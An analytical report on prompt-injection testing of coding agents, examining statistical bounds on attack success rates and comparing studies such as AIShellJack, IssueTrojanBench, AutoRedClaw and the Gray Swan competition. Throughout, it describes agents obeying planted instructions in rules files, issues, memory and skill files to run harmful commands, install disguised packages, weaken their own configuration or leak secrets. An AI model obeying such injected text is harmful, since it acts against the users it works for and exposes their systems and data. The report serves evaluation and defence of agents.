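A model can pass 720 attempts and still have a weakness, in the same way that a rare manufacturing fault can be missing from a batch of 720 parts. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true rate could be before a run of zeros would become surprising. For independent attempts with the same chance *p* of success, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of no success in *n* attempts, falls to 5%:

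**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42%. If the true attack success rate against a model were higher, 720 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

The ten runs of each scenario are not fully independent, because they share a task, an environment, a harmful goal and probably the injected text. A model that detects a planted instruction in the first run will probably detect it in most of the other nine. In the extreme case, the attack in each scenario would either always succeed or always fail, and the test would amount to 72 observations. Zero successes in 72 gives an upper bound of 4.1%, about ten times the bound for 720 independent runs.

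The right bound lies somewhere between 0.42% and 4.1%. For any given average success rate, ten clean runs in a scenario are least likely when all scenarios are equally vulnerable, and most likely when attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The 4.1% bound therefore holds however successes cluster by scenario, while the 0.42% bound requires assuming that they don't cluster at all.

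On the cautious assumption, the bound stays at 4.1% even when the three Claude models are combined. Their 2,160 attempts without a success would give 0.14% if each counted separately, but all three models faced the same 72 scenarios, and they come from one company with presumably similar training. Testing more models shows how those models behave but adds no new attacks.

### Clustering of repeated runs

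The tendency of runs within a scenario to end alike is called clustering, and a standard formula from survey statistics expresses what it costs:

**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, which is ten, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike those runs are. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario resemble each other no more than runs of different scenarios do, and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. For a Claude model with no successes in 720 attempts, the bound changes as follows:

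| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

A row of zeros contains no information about *ρ*, so an estimate has to come from another test. The nearest match is the browser test in the Opus 5 system card, where Anthropic also gave the attacker ten attempts per scenario and published rates for both attempts and scenarios. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.93% of 1,290 attempts. These roughly 12 successes were well spread out, across nine of the 129 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, or about 48 times, but in only 11 scenarios.

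These figures imply a *ρ* between 0.05 and 0.10 for Sonnet 5 and at least 0.35 for Opus 5. Applied to the Trajectory Labs test, the Sonnet 5 values would give an upper bound of 0.6% to 0.8%, and the Opus 5 value would give about 1.7% or more. This estimate is rough because the browser test used different attackers and another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork. Still, it suggests that an upper bound of one or two percent is more realistic than 0.4%.

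Clustering also affects how to interpret the 42 successful attacks on Codex in Auto-review. They could come from just five scenarios, four that succeeded in all ten runs and a fifth that succeeded twice, or from 42 scenarios that each succeeded once. If they are concentrated in a few scenarios, OpenAI might be able to fix those weaknesses one by one, but an attacker who finds one can rely on it. If they are spread across 42 scenarios, well over half of the scenarios tested can get through, but any given attack usually fails, and OpenAI would have to make the model or the reviewer more consistent in general. If every scenario had the same 5.83% chance of success per run, about 45% of them would succeed at least once in ten runs.

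Real tests produce both patterns. The Opus 5 system card reports two tests in which attacks on Opus 5 had almost the same attempt-level success rate. Both tests again used extended thinking and no safeguards, with 200 attempts in each scenario. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, and all of these roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. In the coding test, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, and these roughly 45 successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios.

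The uncertainty around the Codex rate also depends on how much the runs clustered. With 42 successes in 720 runs, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 8% if the runs were independent and about 2% to 14% if they clustered completely.

The gap between Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review is probably real for attacks of this kind, although the published percentages alone do not quite establish it. One way to test the gap is to count only the scenarios where one product failed and the other did not. In the worst case, all 42 successes would come from five scenarios, so Codex would have failed in five where Claude Code did not, with none the other way round. Two equally vulnerable products would produce a split as lopsided as five to none about once in 16 tests, which falls just short of the usual standard of one in 20. Six such scenarios would meet that standard, and 42 would meet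 it easily.

The evidence for a gap between the unrestricted modes is stronger. The 137 successful attacks on Codex in Full Access must have come from at least 14 scenarios. If the reconstructed count is right, no single Claude model failed in more than two scenarios in bypassPermissions. Even a split of 14 to two would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000 if the products were equally vulnerable. Despite the other uncertainties, GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable than the Claude models to this set of attacks under these settings.

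### Attacks outside the sample

These bounds all assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample from a larger pool. The most natural pool is everything that Trajectory Labs' attackers might have written for this job, with Opus 4.7 as the source model and the same sorts of goals and browser tools. The 4.1% bound applies to another scenario from that pool, but not to an attacker who uses a technique nobody at Trajectory Labs thought of, or who practises against auto mode until something works. Running each scenario a thousand times would not change this, because it would only measure the same 72 attacks more precisely.

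This is why a single successful injection elsewhere doesn't contradict the zero result. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published less than three weeks after the announcement, the pseudonymous security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported an injection that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode.

The effect of the choice of pool is easiest to see where several testers have measured the same models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own average rates for indirect injection against the three GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant. The order is reversed on a Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 system card, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The two tests count attempts differently,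 but that alone would not normally reverse a ranking, so the attacks and environments must also differ in ways that matter to these models.

The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol also vary from test to test. Single attack attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is close to OpenAI's own average and far below the 19.03% that Trajectory Labs measured in Full Access. The Trajectory Labs attacks may have been stronger, or the screenshot tasks may have exposed a particular weakness in Sol, and either would explain the difference without anyone having made an error.

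A second pool of scenarios provides some evidence for auto mode. In the Claude Cowork browser test, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Zero in 129 gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the cautious assumption. This makes it less likely that the Trajectory Labs result was due to a lucky selection of 72 scenarios. But Anthropic designed and ran this test, and the evidence again concerns browsers, not repositories.

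The coding test in the same system card made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic turned on the probes that scan tool results, but it reports no figure with the action classifier added. Attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts, with at least one success in four of the scenarios. At rates that low, a test with ten runs per scenario could easily miss the weakness.

Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying at a conference before the announcement that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The Trajectory Labs test supports the narrower claim that attacks tailored to an older Claude model rarely or never work on the newer ones in auto mode. That is still a strong result, because at least 14 of the same scenarios worked against a leading rival in Full Access.

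### What outsiders cannot check

A search found no report by Trajectory Labs itself, no scenario-level data and no reply from OpenAI. wunderwuzzi notes that the evaluation also seems to have no published benchmark name, which makes it harder to look up or repeat. OpenAI published its own figures for GPT-5.6 in an update on 3 August, four days before Anthropic's announcement, so they cannot be a response to it.

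The biggest omission is the number of successful attacks in each scenario. A table with 72 rows and one column for each model and mode would answer most of the statistical questions above without revealing any attack text. It would show whether attacks succeed against Codex in five scenarios or forty, and whether Auto-review stops whole classes of attack or only some runs of each. Labelling each row as coding, other text tools or browser would also answer the question about coding work.

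Anthropic's post also does not give the success rate against Opus 4.7, the source model, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the attacks were. The Full Access result shows that some of them worked, but those 137 successes could have come from as few as 14 scenarios. Attacks that work on no model cannot be used to compare how well models resist them. If only 14 scenarios contained a working attack, Claude's zero result would be based on only those 14, and the cautious upper bound on the success rate against Claude of attacks known to work would be about 19%. The true number of effective scenarios is probably higher, because the attackers had optimised their text against a real model and would have had little reason to keep failures.

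Anthropic also does not explain whether a program or a language model judged if an attack had succeeded, or whether the success rate includes runs in which the agent never reached the injected text. It does not describe what the testers did when Codex stopped to ask the user for approval. Approving these requests will produce more successful attacks than ending the run.

There are also no figures for how often the agents finished the user's task, so unfinished work could partly explain a low attack success rate. Interruptions by the classifier are unlikely to explain much of the Claude result, because attacks almost never succeeded in bypassPermissions either, where no classifier could interrupt the work. The Claude models may still have abandoned some tasks themselves when they met an injection. Completion rates for the same 72 scenarios, with and without the injected text, would show whether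 they did.

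## Academic tests of coding agents on poisoned repositories and issues

Academic researchers usually publish much of what the Trajectory Labs comparison leaves out, including their tasks, scoring rules and task completion rates. They also place their attacks in the project files and bug reports that coding agents handle every day. But their results go out of date quickly, and none of the main studies tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the studies also let the agents act without asking for permission.

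### AIShellJack and the rules file

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, ran the earliest large test. Their program, AIShellJack, opens a coding editor, loads a project and asks the agent to refactor (reorganise) the code. Each project contained a rules file, the kind developers download to teach an agent a language's conventions, in which the researchers had inserted an instruction to run a harmful command. They wrote 314 of these instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods.

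Attacks on Cursor v1.2.2 succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on which of five projects the agent was working on. Cursor selected the model automatically and ran every command without approval. The researchers ran each test once, with a three-minute limit.

The researchers used a lenient definition of success, counting an attack if the agent ran a command that sufficiently resembled the intended one, even if the command achieved nothing. They checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully done what the attacker wanted. If that share held across all the results, the top success rate would fall from 84.1% to about 75%. Many commands were also fairly mild. The 56 that gathered information about the system succeeded 91.1% of the time, while the nine that sent data out succeeded 55.6% of the time.

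Requiring approval for commands would not have stopped every attack. In 277 of 314 cases in a further test, the agent wrote the harmful commands into the project's own code, where a developer might later run them during ordinary work.

These rates are mostly of historical interest because the editor and the models are more than a year old. Using a rules file also helped the attacker, since an agent is supposed to obey such files. Later studies placed the attack in bug reports, the project's own code and the agent's memory.

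### Malicious issues in IssueTrojanBench

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop on malicious issues. It turned six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious versions. Each version directed the agent towards one of four harmful actions: installing a disguised package, weakening the agent's own configuration, planting a script that would run again later, or exhausting the computer's resources. The malicious instruction could be in the issue itself, a comment, a PDF, a web page, the source code or an image's alternative text.

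The researchers ran all 696 versions in six combinations of product and model, for 4,176 runs. According to Promptfoo's attack catalogue entry *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs, or 66.5%. The average rates were 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code.

These averages look like a ranking of products, but each product ran a different set of models. The comparison that holds the product fixed is more informative. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), a blog post by a vendor of code review software, reports that attacks on Cursor succeeded 41.1% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.8% of the time with GPT-5.3 Codex. The published averages then determine the remaining cells:

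| Product | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Desktop | 84.8% | 73.6% | Not tested | 79.2% |
| Cursor | 84.8% | 73.6% | 41.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Code | Not tested | Not tested | 41.1% | 41.1% |

Some summaries of the study list different combinations, but only this grid reproduces all the averages. Claude Code was no safer than Cursor running the same model. Codex Desktop had a worse average than Cursor only because it was not tested with Sonnet 4.6.

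The rows agree more closely than independent runs normally would. Each model must have produced nearly the same number of successes in both products that ran it, to within about one run out of 696. Five of the six delivery routes also had the same success rate, 72.2%, and changing the language, capitalisation or position made no difference. Most likely, versions of the same issue with the same harmful action nearly always had the same result. If so, the clustering problem in the Trajectory Labs test is more severe here, and the 696 versions are closer to two dozen independent cases, one for each pairing of a seed issue with a harmful action.

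The type of attack made as much difference as the model. Disguised packages succeeded in 96.6% of runs, configuration changes in 84.7%, recurring scripts in 59.8% and resource exhaustion in 24.9%. Even if every failed package attack was against Sonnet 4.6, that model must still have installed the package about 90% of the time. The other three types of attack must therefore have succeeded against it no more than about 25% of the time. Its overall rate of 41.1% depends heavily on how many package attacks the researchers included. The package result also fits Willison's worry about malicious packages.

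Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a blog post about the study, attributes the low rate for image text (16.7%) to image processing that removes the text before the model receives it. Hyrax attributes it to Sonnet 4.6 treating such text as unimportant, and only this explanation would mean that the model resisted the injection.

### Whether the harness adds protection

Singh and colleagues conclude that almost all the resistance came from the models and that the harness added little. According to an earlier post by Daniel Vaughan, the model explicitly refused in 1,160 of the 1,400 failed attacks, and in the other 240 the instruction failed because of how the agent judged its source. Vaughan credits these 240 to the model as well. Hyrax credits them to the agent, but adds that the model first had to classify the source as low in authority. Either way, no independent check in the harness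 seems to have stopped an attack.

The permission settings make that less surprising. Vaughan describes the agents as running in "autonomous execution mode", so no developer was there to reject an action. The phrase does not establish whether Codex's sandbox was on. The standard sandbox blocks the network access an agent needs to download a package, yet package attacks almost always succeeded. So either Codex Desktop had network access, or it received approval automatically, or the scorer counted failed installations. In all three cases, the study did not measure how much protection a working sandbox and a human reviewer would give.

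Vaughan argues that the sandbox in the command-line version of Codex would have blocked most of these attacks, but he did not test this. The study's conclusion is broader than its finding, which is that switching between these three harnesses makes almost no difference when the agents act autonomously.

Other studies found larger differences between harnesses. In one project, Liu and colleagues ran the same models in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, again with automatic approval. With Claude 4 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time in Copilot and 69.1% in Cursor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 41.1% of the time in Copilot and at least 73.9% in Cursor. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) studied malicious setup instructions. According to Vaughan, it found that a model could catch an attack in one harness and install the malicious package in another.

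Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the largest differences, in *AutoRedClaw*. They used a language model to write attacks, along with the files and web pages needed to run them, and assembled a benchmark of 330 cases. Most cases concern files that an agent reloads every session, such as its standing instructions, memory and skills (reusable packages of instructions). 150 "inject" cases test whether outside content can get malicious text into these files. Another 150 "trigger" cases start with the text already there and test whether the agent acts on it during a later task.

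They ran the same models in several harnesses for general-purpose assistants, with each vendor's default settings. These were the results for the inject cases:

| Harness | GPT-5.4: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.4: tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5: attacks succeeded | Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Nanobot | 52.7% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
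| ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 57.3% | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 9.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% | 50.0% |

ZeroClaw and SeClaw, which are designed for security, lowered the attack success rate by more than 40 points with the model unchanged. That is about as much as changing the model did in IssueTrojanBench. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenClaw, because Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Nanobot had no such disadvantage and was still far more vulnerable than ZeroClaw. A harness can therefore give a lot of protection if its defences are on and cover the attack.

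### What the user asks for

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attacks the same and varied what the user asked the agent to do. They took 20 real repositories in four programming languages and poisoned each in two ways, so that running the wrong file would send a secret to an outside server. The agent had to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. The researchers combined these tasks with four styles of request and three sets of skills and rules, for 1,920 runs of Codex v0.130.0 with GPT-5.4. All runs took place in containers, where the agent could do anything without approval.

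An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached a dummy server, a much stricter standard than AIShellJack's. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug, so the risk varied about fivefold depending on which ordinary task the user chose.

The wording of the request mattered less. Attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time with the researchers' baseline wording, 19.4% with a very short, underspecified request, and 26.2% with a hurried request full of typing errors. Only the drop for the short request was statistically significant, and only barely (odds ratio 0.71 relative to the baseline, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers picked these styles from a set of 15 after a preliminary experiment on part of the benchmark showed that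 they differed most from the baseline. Selecting styles this way tends to exaggerate their effects.

Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the drop. In their results, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned files. Their case study suggests that it makes the agent explore less. In one project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after the baseline request. After the short request, it made 37 calls, ran two test commands, and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. The second explanation fits the rest of the data better. If agents had discovered more poisoned files, they should have warned the user more often, but the warning rate fell slightly, from 11.8% to 10.6%.

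Liu and colleagues had earlier tried five versions of the user's request in AIShellJack and found little effect, with 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeding each time. Twenty attacks per version are too few to detect a difference of five percentage points, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect, with successes ranging from none to 19 out of 20 across five versions of the text around the harmful command.

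In *Beyond the Payload*, adding explicit security rules made Codex warn the user more often but didn't reliably reduce the attacks' success rate, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run.

Much of what Zhu and colleagues measured is also not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the attacker had planted working code that could run without persuading the model of anything. In a separate breakdown, attacks succeeded in 44.7% of the runs where the task was to run the tests. The agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of these runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. In roughly one in six successful attacks, therefore, the secret leaked without the agent having read the file. A human developer running the same tests would have leaked it too. A sandbox without network access would prevent this, but training a model to ignore planted instructions would not.

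### How a less capable agent can look safer

The short requests show a general problem with attack success rates. An agent has to reach the injected text, follow it and then manage to carry out the harmful action, so the rate is a product of three probabilities:

**ASR = P(reaches the text) × P(follows it, once reached) × P(carries it out, once followed)**

Suppose two agents each follow injected instructions 30% of the time when they encounter them. The first reaches the injected text in 90% of runs and completes 90% of the harmful actions it attempts, so its attack success rate (ASR) is about 24%. The second is much less capable, and both figures are 60%, so its ASR is about 11%. The second agent would look more than twice as safe because of its lower capability, even though it is just as likely to follow the injected instructions it encounters.

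An agent also scores better if it often runs no commands. In AIShellJack, GitHub Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet ran no commands in 26.8% of tests, so attacks could not succeed in those. Attacks succeeded in about 71% of the tests in which it did run commands, compared with the published rate of 52.2% across all tests. The three-minute limit could similarly have favoured slower agents.

AutoRedClaw shows how much this can matter when comparing Codex with Claude Code. Besides the cases about persistent files, it includes 30 standard injection cases, in which the attack has to work within a single session. It reports that seven of these attacks (23.3%) succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 and five (16.7%) against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 41% for Codex and 7% to 34% for Claude Code. The difference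 in completed tasks is larger, with 21 (70.0%) for Codex and 11 (36.7%) for Claude Code.

A user wants the agent to complete the task and the attack to fail. Li and colleagues score these outcomes separately, but their totals limit how often both could have happened. Codex completed at least 14 tasks safely, even if all seven successful attacks on it happened in tasks it completed. Claude Code completed at most 11 safely, and only if it completed none of the tasks in which the attack succeeded. Codex therefore completed more of the 30 cases safely, despite its higher attack success rate.

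The cases about persistent files gave the opposite result. Attacks on Codex succeeded in 65.0% of both the inject and the trigger cases, compared with 26.7% and 21.7% for Claude Code. The percentages for these two agents are consistent with 60 cases in each group, and several are impossible with the full 150, so Li and colleagues probably left out files that coding agents do not use. If so, Codex safely finished between 10 and 21 of the 60 trigger tasks, and Claude Code between 17 and 30. Claude Code probably did better here, even allowing for the tasks it did not finish.

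It is unclear why Claude Code finished so few tasks. It may have abandoned tasks when it noticed an attack, which could be the right decision. It may have been less capable, since Sonnet 4.5 is an older model than GPT-5.4. The default settings may also have been responsible, because nobody in an unattended test can approve a command that requires permission. Running the same tasks without attacks would help separate these explanations, but the published results for the two agents include only tasks with an attack.

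A more secure agent can complete nearly as many tasks as a less secure one, but this depends partly on the model. With Sonnet 4.5, ZeroClaw completed 75.3% of the inject tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 76.0%, and its attack success rate was less than a third of OpenClaw's. With GPT-5.4, however, ZeroClaw's completion rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's.

Some newer benchmarks directly measure the trade-off between completing the task and resisting injection. *RepoGuardBench* tests four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder with eight simple defences, and scores both code repair and resistance to the injection. Comparing sizes within one model family should help show when a model appears to resist an injection only because it lacks the ability to carry it out.

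### Why the rates do not form a league table

The four main studies tested overlapping products, so it is tempting to combine their results into one ranking. But they counted different things under different conditions:

| Study | Products | Location of the attack | Permissions | What counted as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor 1.2.2; Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Rules file | Automatic approval | A similar command ran | 41.1% to 84.1% |
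| Singh and colleagues | Codex Desktop; Cursor; Claude Code | Issues and linked material | Autonomous | The agent took the unsafe action | 41.1% to 84.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex 0.130.0 | Test and build files | No approval needed | The secret reached a server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |
| Li and colleagues | Codex; Claude Code | Persistent files; other task content | Vendor defaults | The attacker's intended result appeared | 16.7% to 65.0% |

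Codex with GPT-5.4 appears in three of these studies. Attacks on it succeeded 73.6% of the time in IssueTrojanBench, about 23% on average in *Beyond the Payload*, and either 65.0% or 23.3% in AutoRedClaw, depending on the type of case. In a combined table, Codex's rate could be above or below Claude Code's 41.1% from IssueTrojanBench, depending on which figure was used.

Comparisons within each study are safer, and they favor Claude Code over Codex. Claude Code had a lower attack success rate in IssueTrojanBench, AutoRedClaw and a smaller comparison by Zhu and colleagues, which used Claude Code v2.1.12 with Sonnet 4.6. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attacks succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, compared with 5.83% against Codex. But in all of these tests Claude Code ran Claude models and Codex ran OpenAI models. Only IssueTrojanBench also ran both companies' models in the same coding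 product, and the Claude models kept their advantage there. AutoRedClaw ran both companies' models in its general-purpose assistants, where Sonnet 4.5 had no consistent advantage over GPT-5.4.

The choice of attacks alone can change the attack success rate from almost zero to more than half. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on their own benchmark and on older ones. Attacks succeeded in no more than 1% of attempts on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, 40.0% on DTap and 64.7% on their own inject cases.

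## Shared benchmarks and attacks that adapt to the target

GPT-5.4's rates differ so much between studies partly because each team wrote its own attacks. A shared benchmark avoids this by running the same collection of attacks against every vendor's model. Gray Swan's public competition has produced such collections. Several AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), helped design the competition. The attacks in a fixed collection don't change in response to the model being tested, so testers also use attackers that adapt to the model.

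### Results of the Gray Swan competition

The participants attacked 13 models from nine developers and succeeded at least sometimes against each one. Dziemian and colleagues report the lowest success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and the highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) had similar rates to Opus 4.5. Participants found at least one working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards these results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

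Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, at 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for graphical interfaces and 4.82% for other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because their coding conversations, adapted from real sessions, resembled the models' safety training. Participants also chose which scenarios to attack, so some of the difference may come from differences between the attackers in each setting. Only one strategy ranked among the three most successful in more than one setting, so a model's overall rate is a poor guide to its rate in coding.

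Counting only attacks that stayed hidden from the user exaggerated the difference between the models. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, and in about 53% of those the agent's reply also passed the check for concealment, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the attempts that triggered the harmful action passed that check, so its 0.5% success rate implies that roughly 2% of attempts triggered the action. Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's if the attack has to stay hidden, but about eight times if any harmful action counts.

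These results are for models without their usual protections. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some apply by default, and disabled extended thinking on most models. The tests used no permission mode or action classifier.

The competition was also not fully independent of the vendors. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it and commented on its design and on the paper, although Gray Swan ran it and wrote up the results. Some of the developers Gray Swan tests are also its customers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company advertises private red-teaming and safety training for models alongside its benchmarks.

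*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack, and the competition could not measure how common such inputs are.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

After the competition, Gray Swan took 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and replayed them against all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

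| Model the attacks had beaten | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Replay on the source model | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues infer that the attacks that beat robust models work widely because they exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. They also infer that many of the other attacks rely on simpler tricks.

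Selection could produce much of the same pattern. If attacks simply vary in strength and models vary in how strong an attack must be to beat them, anything that beats Opus 4.5 would usually beat Qwen3 VL as well, but most attacks that beat Qwen3 VL would be too weak for Opus 4.5. The attacks on Opus 4.5 also come only from scenarios in which somebody beat it, and those scenarios may be easier for an attacker whatever the model. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenarios would help separate these explanations.

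The choice of source model also affects comparisons between old and new models. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Google had probably made real progress, but the collection included attacks written specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none written for Gemini 3 Pro.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. One template, which presented the task as part of a simulation, accounted for 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Gray Swan found five such families of attacks, and each of four families came from a single participant.

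### Who received the attacks

UK AISI and US CAISI received all of the competition data. AI companies received only the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The public received the software for running the scenarios and 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL but not against any closed model. Dziemian explains that sharing the data this way lets companies train defences, while the withheld attacks keep the benchmark useful.

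The arrangement is sensible, but it protects the test better for some vendors than for others. Anthropic received the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, which were the ones that worked on the most models. The attacks it did not receive had mostly succeeded against other companies' models, and the replays suggest that few of them would have worked on Opus. The held-out attacks are therefore the easier part of the collection for Anthropic, which has the most robust model. Only new attacks can restore the difficulty, so Gray Swan has good reason to repeat the competition with new scenarios. The two government institutes have everything they need to run the full benchmark themselves, so they could also check a vendor's published score.

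### The benchmark in the Opus 5 system card

The benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card comes from a round in early 2026. It has 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models and 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. It replaced Gray Swan's older ART benchmark, whose attacks Claude models had come to resist so well that the scores no longer separated one release from the next.

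The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 (2.6%) and Sonnet 5 (5.9%) were in the same range. Every comparable model from another company had a higher rate: 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic excludes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the comparison because participants had attacked it directly during the competition.

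Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. That difference could only have helped the other companies' models, so it cannot explain Claude's lead.

Prior exposure might explain part of it. If Gray Swan shared the data from this round as it had before, Anthropic would have received the attacks that beat earlier Claude models and could have trained Opus 5 on them. OpenAI and Meta would have had the same opportunity with their own models. Anthropic states that the environments in its browser test never appeared in training, but it does not say the same about the Gray Swan benchmark.

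The number of successes is also small. In a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once per model, these rates correspond to about two, six and 35 successes. The difference between two and six could easily be chance, so this benchmark alone is weak evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Opus 5 and Sol, particularly because all the Claude models did better than all the comparable models from other companies. But that gap was measured on only 28 scenarios, and several of Sol's failures probably came from the same ones.

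Anthropic does not report a separate rate for coding on this benchmark, so the comparison between vendors combines coding with other tasks, as in the Trajectory Labs test.

### Success within k attempts

The success rate for one attempt does not determine the rate for 15. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that each of k attempts has the same independent chance of success, p, so it does not hold when some attacks succeed often and most never do. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks where one always works and 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, and the formula gives a 14% chance of success within 15 attempts. An attacker who tries 15 different attacks has a similar chance, 15%, of including the one that works. But an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 15 times still has only a 1% chance, because the other 99 fail however often they are repeated.

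Trying different attacks does not help either if a scenario has no working attack at all. The calculation therefore has to give each scenario *i* its own probability *p*ᵢ and then average the results:

**Success within k attempts = average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k**

With more than one attempt, this average is lower than the simple formula gives unless all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or where no attack works. As *k* grows, the result approaches the share of scenarios in which some attack works, rather than 100%.

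Published results from three tests show how large the error can be. One is an older Gray Swan benchmark, apparently ART before Gray Swan corrected its grading, whose results for Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Another is Anthropic's coding test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker:

| Test and model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
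|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan 2026, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan 2026, Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Older Gray Swan, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Older Gray Swan, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Shade coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 200 | 46% | 17.5% |
| Shade coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
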